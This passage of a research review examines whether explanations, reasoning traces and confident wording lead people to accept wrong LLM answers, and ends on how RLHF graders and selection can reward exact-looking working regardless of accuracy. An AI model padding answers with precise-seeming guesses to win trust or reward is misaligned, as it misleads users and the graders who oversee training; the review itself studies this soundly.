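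The explanations did little to help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. When asked how well a response without sources justified its answer, participants gave explained right answers an average of 5.52 out of 7 and explained wrong answers 5.51. Explanations also made people less curious about wrong answers, reducing the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% among those who saw only the answer to 28% among those who saw an explanation. In the battery example, a reader who sees the explanation might not ask where the 18% came from.

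### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points when there was no explanation, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model's answer was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the benefit.

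A guessed input has no source, so in the battery answer the model could link only to the city's population statistics. Several participants said they took the mere presence of a link as a good sign, and readers who do the same might also trust the guessed rates more.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions or assign them at random, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

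Figures helped the reader in the Brazil case because both populations were roughly right, and dividing one by the other showed that the answer was wrong. Checking the battery calculation wouldn't reveal a wrong input, because the model got the total by multiplying the inputs. An explanation with a wrong input is therefore still consistent, and people accepted consistent explanations most often.

### Longer explanations, more confidence

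In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or GPT-4o-mini. Using only the explanations, participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions, but people generally thought they were right more often.

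People also had trouble distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities favored the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations did not convey it.

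In a follow-up experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A minimal version of about nine words gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with the minimal version.

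The questions came from trivia and academic exams, so the extra words were mostly facts and reasoning, with no guessed rates to multiply. If the effect also applies to calculations, a longer chain of guesses could be both more convincing and less accurate. For example, adding a fifth guess to the battery calculation, such as the share of discarded batteries that residents take to a shop instead of a recycling center, would make the reply look more thorough. But if that guess is uncertain by a factor of 2 either way and its error is independent of the others, the 90% range for the answer would widen from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 4.0.

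People's confidence in an answer also depended on its wording. It was lowest when the answer began with "I am not sure", higher when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and highest when the model wrote that it was sure. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matches its internal probabilities by keeping only the judgments where the two happened to match. In those judgments, people's confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No participants actually used such a model, though.

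Knowing which answers were doubtful also didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions. They gave the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on those same questions. Similarly, a reader who learns that 4,366 is doubtful still doesn't know the true number, but they can avoid planning around 4,366.

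### Explanations with nothing in them

If a longer explanation raises confidence without helping people judge the answer, perhaps its content hardly matters. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people about to use a library copying machine to let the researcher go first. For a small request, 60% agreed when they heard no reason. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information, 93% agreed. When the researcher gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed.

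Eiband and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with software. They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw real ones, such as how the app would use her age and weight to calculate the calories she needed. The other ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm."

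On most of the trust questions, the median rating was 3 out of 5 without explanations and 4 with either real or empty explanations. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of the ten people in each of the other two groups did.

With groups this small, the difference between zero and four could be due to chance. The empty explanations also contained some information. According to one, the mother would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. That reason is worthless, but the group without explanations presumably never saw the promise of a better result. All four people who chose the salad after the empty explanations said they did so to get the best possible result.

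A bad explanation can also make people trust an AI less than it deserves. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) used an AI that classified images. Participants significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to people.

The two results may be compatible if an explanation loses trust only when the reader can see what is wrong with it. Someone looking at an image can object to an explanation that doesn't make sense, but "because the algorithm calculated it" gives them nothing to disagree with. Similarly, Eriksson found that adding an irrelevant equation to a research abstract raised people's opinion of it, mainly among readers who probably couldn't tell that the equation was irrelevant.

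The line "owners replace 18% of batteries each year" falls between an empty explanation and a meaningful one. It has content, because it could be true or false and the answer depends on it. But a reader who knows nothing about e-bike batteries has no basis for objecting to it.

### Easy to read or easy to check?

Another possible cause is fluency, or how easily a text reads. Kim and colleagues mention it among the superficial cues people might use instead of thinking an explanation through. A direct test would keep the content the same and change only how easily it reads, for example by presenting the battery calculation as either a tidy list or a clumsy paragraph. None of the experiments here did that. Steyvers and colleagues' results on length don't fit this idea well, because people found a nine-word answer less convincing than a 115-word explanation, even though the shorter text is easier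 to read. People may have taken length as a sign of thoroughness.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people make a rough choice about whether checking is worth the trouble. In simplified form, checking makes sense when:

chance that the check reveals a mistake × value of avoiding the mistake > effort of the check

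If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task themselves, many people will accept the answer without checking it. They should accept fewer wrong answers when the explanation makes checking much easier.

The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to choose which of four possible exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the studies it was right 80% of the time. In some versions the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would discover the mistake.

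The highlighted path made no difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted in small and medium mazes, but it reduced the number in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on each side. Solving a maze that size takes much more work than following a colored line.

The benefit disappeared when the AI gave the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", and people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. In an exploratory version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

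People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In another study, participants could give up part of their pay for an explanation. Out of a full payment of 100 credits, they were willing to give up about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

The mere presence of an explanation doesn't easily account for these results, because the written directions were also an explanation and didn't increase acceptance of wrong answers. Fluency alone doesn't fit either, because the highlighted path was easier to take in than the directions, yet people accepted fewer wrong answers with it.

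In a maze, though, anything that makes the path easier to see also makes the mistake easier to see, but a paragraph of text may read smoothly even though its claims would take an hour to verify. In that case, fluency might still raise trust.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in some earlier experiments because they did not make the AI's answers easier to check. In one experiment, similar to the battery example, people judged the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the AI explained its answer by listing the ingredients. To check the answer, people had to guess the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which was about as much work as guessing the total.

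The error in the battery answer is also harder to spot than a path through a wall, which is visibly wrong to anyone who looks at it. Careful reading alone can't expose a wrong ownership rate, because 7% looks the same whether the true rate is 7% or 2%.

### Feeling that one understands

Someone who has followed the battery calculation may also feel they now understand how many batteries the city discards. People often overestimate how well they understand things, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it.

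Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower afterward because they had noticed, while trying to explain, how much they didn't know.

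People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta. One proposed reason is that people confuse knowing the names of the parts with knowing how they work. A person who can name the pedals, chain and gears of a bicycle may believe they can explain how it moves.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who use AI explanations. Their participants saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The explanation started from the average risk of 32% and added or subtracted an amount for each fact about the borrower. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by seven percentage points.

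The amounts add up exactly to the AI's estimate, apart from a few negligible ones that the researchers left out. But the model produced that estimate by combining the votes of 100 decision trees, not by adding amounts, and in those trees the effect of one fact can depend on the others. So the sum was correct for each borrower but could mislead someone who tried to predict the AI's estimate for another borrower.

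Participants rated their own understanding on a seven-point scale at several stages. These are the averages for 40 people whom a moderator guided through the study and 107 people who did it alone online:

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
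| After predicting its estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the AI better. But they answered an average of only 2.66 of the 8 test questions correctly, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. After seeing their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

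Writing down how the AI works significantly lowered the ratings only in the moderated study, where people spent more time on the task. In the online study, ratings dropped significantly only after people saw how badly they had done. Anyone might lower their rating after a poor test score, so the online result is weaker evidence for the illusion as Rozenblit and Keil described it.

There is also some doubt about what people learn from trying to explain something. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If so, people may be learning that they overrate themselves in general, rather than that they don't understand one particular mechanism.

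All of this research concerns how people judge their own understanding. It does not show that people who overrate their understanding of a calculation also trust the result too much. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests a connection in the other direction, in which the illusion may grow when people overestimate what a source knows or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

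A calculation is also closer to a procedure than to a mechanism, so the illusion may be weaker there. Most readers of the battery answer could explain the multiplication. They would get stuck only if asked why owners replace 18% of their batteries each year rather than 10% or 30%. If there is an illusion here, it is probably that readers mistake understanding the method for knowing about e-bikes.

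### A successful check of the wrong thing

Of these explanations for overreliance, the effort of checking gives the clearest prediction about the battery answer. Readers can check the multiplication in seconds, but checking the 18% might require a survey of owners. The reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that most readers who check anything will check the multiplication and find it correct.

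Suppose the ranges used earlier for the four guesses are accurate, the guesses' errors are independent, and the model has left nothing out. If the multiplication is correct, the answer has about a 66% chance of being within a factor of 2 of the truth. For a reader who first suspects a 2% chance of a serious multiplication error, checking the multiplication and finding no error should raise their confidence in the answer by only about one percentage point. If a survey confirmed the 18% exactly, the chance would rise from 66% to about 75%.

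The hypothesis is that checking the multiplication raises readers' confidence by far more than that one point. They looked for a mistake and didn't find one, so the answer seems to have passed a test. This would have been a good test in the maze experiments, because a path with no holes did lead to the exit. In the battery answer, nearly all of the uncertainty remains even when the multiplication is correct.

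None of the experiments described here tested this, and the opposite could happen. A reader who checks the multiplication has to type in 0.18, and might wonder for the first time where the model got it. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who worked through the parts of an estimate themselves were somewhat less confident in the result than people who guessed directly.

Researchers could test this by showing three groups of people the same answer. One group would check the multiplication, another would spend ten minutes looking for the replacement rate, and the third would read the answer as usual. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the answer is within a factor of 2 of the truth. If the hypothesis is right, people who checked the multiplication would be much more confident than those who only read the answer, even when the model's guesses were bad. People who searched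 for the replacement rate and found nothing might be less confident, which would be reasonable because the model probably hadn't found it either.

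## Does seeing a model's reasoning help people catch its errors?

Most of the explanations in those experiments argued for an answer. A reasoning trace can include things an argument would leave out, such as an abandoned attempt or a guess the model kept changing, which could give readers reason to doubt the answer. But a trace also looks like a lot of work, and readers may take that as a sign that the answer is good.

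Researchers have tested this in several experiments since late 2025. Visible reasoning generally made people trust the model more or accept more of its answers. Whether it made them accept more wrong answers is much less clear.

### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that combined all three ratings, with the most weight on personality fit, determined whether hiring the candidate was correct. Participants studied ten past decisions to work out what mattered.

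For each of 40 candidates, participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision. Gemini never received the personality ratings. Participants saw them only for the last 20 candidates, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked this information.

One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. A second group also saw a line of reasoning that led to the recommendation. A third group saw that line of reasoning and two others that reached the same conclusion. The reasoning was an edited version of Gemini's and appeared word by word, as in a chatbot.

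| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without personality ratings | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with personality ratings | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the personality ratings, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Seeing the reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, even when they knew the AI lacked the most important fact about the candidate. Knowing that fact also improved their accuracy less when they saw the reasoning. Brief and long reasoning raised agreement by about the same amount, although Steyvers and colleagues had found that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations.

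The gain is accuracy with the personality ratings minus accuracy without them, so it could be smaller because people did worse with the ratings or because they did better without them. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information.

A rough calculation suggests that people with the ratings also did worse. Without the ratings, brief reasoning raised agreement by 1.3 points, so it can't have raised accuracy by more than that unless it also made people better at spotting bad recommendations. If it didn't, accuracy with the ratings must have fallen by at least 0.7 points, because the accuracy gain shrank by 2.0 points. Agreement rose by 4.0 points at that stage, so at least 2.35 of those points must have been agreement with wrong recommendations. The same calculation for long reasoning gives at least 2.8 of 4.4 points. Sampling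 error could change these figures, but they suggest that more than half of the extra agreement was with wrong recommendations.

A worker at the city's recycling center may be in a similar position when reading the battery answer. They might know that a local company collects most used batteries, so the share entering the city's waste is far below 35%. If the hiring result applies to estimates, seeing the model's calculation would make them give this knowledge less weight than they should. However, participants in the hiring study had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, which most chatbot users don't do.

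### More trust without better scores

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic questions like those on the U.S. law school admission test. Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once on each question and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. The chatbot answered five of the ten correctly.

One group saw only GPT-5's answers, and another also saw a summary of GPT-5's reasoning. A third group saw the full reasoning trace of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and had to press a button to see its answer.

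| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Questions people thought they had answered correctly | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The first two groups are easy to compare because they used the same model. Summaries significantly raised trust, by about a fifth of a point, but did not improve scores. Fernandes and colleagues don't report how many right and wrong answers people accepted, and accepting more of both could have left the scores unchanged.

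People who saw full traces did significantly worse than those who saw only answers, but the traces may not be the reason. They came from a different, smaller model, and participants had to read them before they could see the answer. The researchers chose questions on which both models scored the same, but the smaller model's wrong arguments could still have been more misleading or harder to follow. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both problems and argue that the button should have helped by giving people time to think for themselves.

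Participants' descriptions suggest that many did not use that time. In the full-trace group, 35% said they relied on the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. The share who said they worked out an answer and compared it with the chatbot's reasoning was 21% in the full-trace group and 29% in the summary group. Some people found the full traces a burden. One called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the model for a shorter version, which gave them something like the summary the other group saw.

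All three groups were overconfident. Their average confidence in their own answers was between 81 and 83 out of 100, but they were right on only 55% to 62% of the questions. Their Brier scores averaged 0.29 for answers only, 0.30 for summaries and 0.34 for full traces, all worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by marking their confidence as 50 every time.

Summaries and traces also made the chatbot seem more interesting and exciting, and people who rated it higher on these qualities overestimated their scores more. Once the researchers accounted for these ratings, trust no longer predicted overestimation. They suggest that people mistook a smooth, enjoyable exchange for a sign that they were doing well. However, participants gave these ratings after finishing the questions, so they may have enjoyed the chatbot more because they thought they had done well.

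### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Palod and colleagues counted how often people accepted right and wrong answers, which the other two experiments did not do. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants were high school graduates who knew enough science to follow the text but usually not enough to solve the problems, and they lost 25 cents of a possible bonus for each answer they misjudged. Each of the five groups had about 25 people, and each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

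| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

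The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that both significantly increased false trust compared with showing only the answer. Their results don't support this. False trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. Those who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart.

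In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust in answers shown alone to participants knowing too little to judge them. But they recruited all the groups in the same way, so this explanation implies that the traces helped people who lacked the knowledge to judge the answers themselves.

Both the summaries and the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. The summaries' gains were 5.6 and 3.2 points, although the paper says that only the arguments improved both.

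These differences are uncertain because the groups were small. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments. For wrong answers, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 100) = 0.14

The trace could have reduced or increased acceptance of wrong answers by up to 14 points. Acceptance of right answers rose by about 15 points, with a range of roughly 2 to 28. The true ranges are probably somewhat wider, because this calculation treats each person's judgments as independent. The experiment gives some evidence that traces help people accept right answers, but hardly any about how traces affect acceptance of wrong ones.

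Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they could not, as most people would for the battery question, those who saw the trace judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer. Their false trust was also lower, at 43.9% compared with 54.3%. The trace group had the best results of the five conditions on both measures, but this part of the sample contains even fewer judgments.

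### Traces that seem helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached it. They found 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful but 56.5% of the traces, even though only the traces came from the model that had solved the problems.

The published figures make it possible to work out how often people accepted right and wrong answers, depending on whether they found the trace helpful:

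| Opinion of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

People accepted 84% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful, but only 22% when they didn't. The helpful-looking traces may have led them to accept wrong answers, or they may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer. Either way, finding a trace helpful was poor evidence that the answer was right, since 51 of the 113 answers whose traces they found helpful were wrong.

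The average for all traces therefore combines some that convinced readers of almost anything with others that made them suspicious. The multiplication in the battery answer seems more likely to convince readers, because it contains no hesitation or confusing steps.

### Arguments for and against the answer

Of the five groups, people who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. DeepSeek V3 wrote these arguments, with up to 250 words for each side.

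People who saw the two-sided arguments accepted about 7 percentage points fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. The range ran from 21 points fewer to 7 points more, so the benefit could be due to chance. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for people who saw the trace. The trace mainly helped people accept right answers, while the arguments also helped them reject wrong ones. The arguments may therefore be the better choice when accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

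People who saw both sides accepted 57.3% of all the answers, the same as people who saw only the answer, so adding objections didn't make people reject more answers overall.

In Palod and colleagues' example, the model correctly answers a calculus question. The argument against its answer is a list of possible mistakes, such as forgetting to divide by two, with no claim that the model made any of them. A reader who can't do the calculation has no way to tell whether these objections matter.

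An argument against the battery answer could be more specific, for example by pointing out that 7% might be a share of households instead of residents, which a reader could look into. But a model can probably raise objections like this to any estimate, including a good one, so an objection alone wouldn't show that the total is wrong.

### Finding an error when told to look

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) asked people to find the step that contained a mistake, whereas participants in the experiments above had to decide whether an answer was right. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, read GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic word problems, factual questions or logic puzzles. The researchers planted an error in some of the texts, either a wrong calculation or a statement that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

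They compared six ways of laying out the reasoning. Here are the results for the plain steps and for the two formats most like a decomposed estimate:

| Format | Planted errors located | Correct reasoning wrongly flagged | Chosen as the best format overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

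People can evidently find errors in a model's reasoning when they are looking for them and the text is short. The most popular format among participants was also one of the worst for finding errors. Listing the quantities to be estimated at the start of a calculation might therefore make it look better organized without making it easier to check.

The comparison between formats is weak, however, because the percentages come from small counts. Participants located about 21 of 22 errors with plain steps and 12 of 21 with a plan, and they raised two false alarms with plain steps and five with a plan. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could have spotted a mistake by comparing the versions.

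Real traces can also be far longer than these texts, which averaged about four steps. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens, or word fragments, for one small model's traces on math questions. It presents a tool that turns a trace into an interactive diagram with short summaries. In a test with 18 people, the diagrams helped them understand the reasoning better and with less effort than the raw text. The test measured comprehension, effort and people's confidence in judging the model's process, but better comprehension may not lead people to accept fewer wrong answers.

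The errors that Lim and colleagues planted were also visible in the text, unlike a wrong replacement rate in the battery answer, so someone who found every planted error could still miss a bad guess.

### Missing steps

A missing step is harder to notice than a false one. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with moral judgments in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a situation, along with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. They left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

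| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

In a study by Park and colleagues, most people noticed contradictions and invented details, but only 39.4% reported an error when a step was missing. Some of them were probably guessing, since 15.5% reported an error when there wasn't one. The researchers acknowledge that readers may sometimes have found the missing step too obvious to need stating.

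Missing steps were also the most common flaw when the researchers used GPT-5.2 to look for errors in ordinary reasoning from six models. It found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts. The battery calculation has the same kind of flaw, since it leaves out the batteries inside scrapped bikes and nothing in the multiplication would prompt a reader to think of them.

People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who read intact reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who reported an error gave an average rating of 1.99. This suggests that people trust the system less when they notice an error, so visible reasoning can protect them only from errors they notice. But some people may have looked harder for errors because they already disagreed with the verdict. The experiment also had no group that saw the verdict without reasoning, so it can't show whether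 the reasoning raised trust.

### How sure the reasoning sounds

Park and colleagues also compared hedged wording (such as "might" and "perhaps"), neutral wording and confident wording (such as "definitely" and "clear"). People reported an error 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral and 40.5% with confident. Their agreement and trust hardly changed.

A confident tone therefore made people less likely to report errors, but they did not say they trusted the system more, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the effect. However, these percentages seem to include intact reasoning, because they average 46%, while the three kinds of flawed reasoning average 58%. Some of the drop may have come from fewer false alarms. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which readers already found hardest to notice.

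In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people each asked a chatbot six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each reply gave an answer and a few steps of reasoning. The researchers varied whether the reasoning was correct and whether the reply ended with a sentence expressing certainty about it, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the model said it was certain, 91% when it said nothing about certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt. The model's statements of certainty or doubt added no information about the question, but the 12-point difference between them was larger than the 8-point difference from a factual error in the reasoning.

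In the Miami example, the flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast, so anyone who rejected the answer because of the bad reasoning made a mistake. The results are therefore about trust in flawed reasoning, not about accepting wrong answers. Sun and colleagues also write that incorrect reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning, but they didn't test a chatbot without reasoning. Every version either displayed its reasoning or let people open it.

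Stated certainty raised trust in this experiment, but confident wording didn't raise it in the experiment on moral judgments. One possible reason is that people read "I feel very certain" as a direct statement of how much to trust the model, but easily overlook a word like "clearly". The topics also differed, and people may change their minds less readily about right and wrong than about geography.

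Guesses in the battery answer, such as "7% of residents own an e-bike", include no words expressing doubt or certainty. If readers treat them like the neutral wording in these experiments, adding a hedge to each guess might lead some of them to look more closely.

### Which answers do people accept more often?

Two of the experiments allow a direct comparison between answers with and without reasoning. The figures for Chen and colleagues come from the stage when people had the personality ratings, and the last column for their study relies on the rough calculation above.

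| Study and format | Change in acceptance of all answers, in points | Change in acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, brief reasoning | +4.0 | Probably up |
| Chen and colleagues, long reasoning | +4.4 | Probably up |
| Palod and colleagues, full trace | +7.2 | −0.2 points |
| Palod and colleagues, summary | +1.2 | −3.2 points |

Acceptance rose in every row, although the increase for summaries was tiny. The results in the last column differ, but the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Palod and colleagues had a margin of error of 14 points either way, so they could easily have missed a real increase of 4 or 5 points in the acceptance of wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change, an experiment would need about 1,600 judgments of wrong answers in each group, or about 400 people per group if each person judged four. Kim and colleagues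 found an increase of nearly 7 points in their larger experiment on explanations.

The studies may also differ in whether the reasoning gave readers any clue to the mistake. When DeepSeek R1 fails at a physics problem, its trace may contain confused steps or changes of direction that make a reader suspicious. In the hiring task, the main problem was that Gemini wasn't given a rating, so its reasoning could be sensible throughout and still lead to the wrong recommendation. The editing would also have removed many signs of doubt, since every line of reasoning that participants saw ended in the same recommendation.

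If this explanation is right, the battery answer is closer to the hiring task, because its errors come from missing facts about e-bikes. A raw trace might still help if it showed the model changing its guesses, but users of the leading commercial models see at most a summary.

None of these experiments varied how precise the guessed numbers in a trace were, and no published study seems to have done so. The arithmetic in the experiment by Lim and colleagues comes closest, but word problems supply the numbers, so a reader can check each one against the question. It is unknown whether readers would question a replacement rate of "17.6%" less often than one of "about 18%", but the results on confident wording give some reason to expect this if readers take the extra digit as a sign of confidence.

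## Do graders and training reward working that only looks rigorous?

The people in those experiments were using a model's answers. Developers also have people and models grade answers, then train new models on the grades. If graders prefer exact-looking working, training can teach a model to produce it whether or not it makes the answers more accurate.

A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Developers then train the original model to write answers that score highly. In the standard version, scores and choices are related like this:

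chance that graders prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose two versions of the battery answer differ only in that one gives 4,366 and the other "about 4,000", and graders choose the exact one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices will score the exact version 0.2 higher. Selection can greatly amplify that slight preference. If a system writes 12 drafts, each equally likely to be exact or rounded and otherwise scored alike, and sends the one with the highest score, it will send an exact answer unless all 12 are rounded, which has a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening.

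### Impossible statistics

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models can be swayed by statistics that couldn't be true. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting figures, then made their own estimate. In one version, they estimated the percentage of customers a company keeps. A senior partner said 85%, a bank 82% and a customer 80%, but an analyst said 49%.

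In some versions, the analyst gave only the number. In others, the analyst described a plausible method, with either no statistics, valid statistics or impossible statistics. In the rest, the analyst used technical jargon from a method that didn't suit the question.

One set of impossible statistics was a 95% interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, supposedly from 2,400 customer accounts. The correct interval for a sample of that size is:

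75% ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) = 75% ± 1.7 percentage points

That is about 3.5 points wide, while the analyst's was 0.06. An interval that narrow would take about 8 million accounts.

The flaws in the other two subjects were harder to spot. In a question about advertising, the analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the advertising had no effect.) There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two equal groups, so the p-value couldn't be below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In a question about a disease, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, although measurement error limits such correlations to about 0.75.

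Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with an index adapted from weight of advice:

Influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

In the customer example, the other three sources average 82.3%. A model that answers 60% has moved 22.3 of the 33.3 points toward the analyst's 49%, so the index is 0.67.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding impossible statistics to the method description raised the index about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Pradhan and Goley argue that the impossible statistics should not have raised it at all. Irrelevant jargon had little effect on the estimates, unlike the nonsense equation that impressed some human readers.

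### Which flaws did the models miss?

The 74% is an average over three subjects, and the results differed quite a bit between them. The next table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over the six models. An equal share would be 25%. The table includes cases where other sources agreed with the analyst.

| What the analyst gave | Customers kept | Advertising | Disease |
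|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Irrelevant jargon | 29–31% | 37–41% | 47–50% |
| Plausible method, no statistics | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| Plausible method, valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Plausible method, impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |

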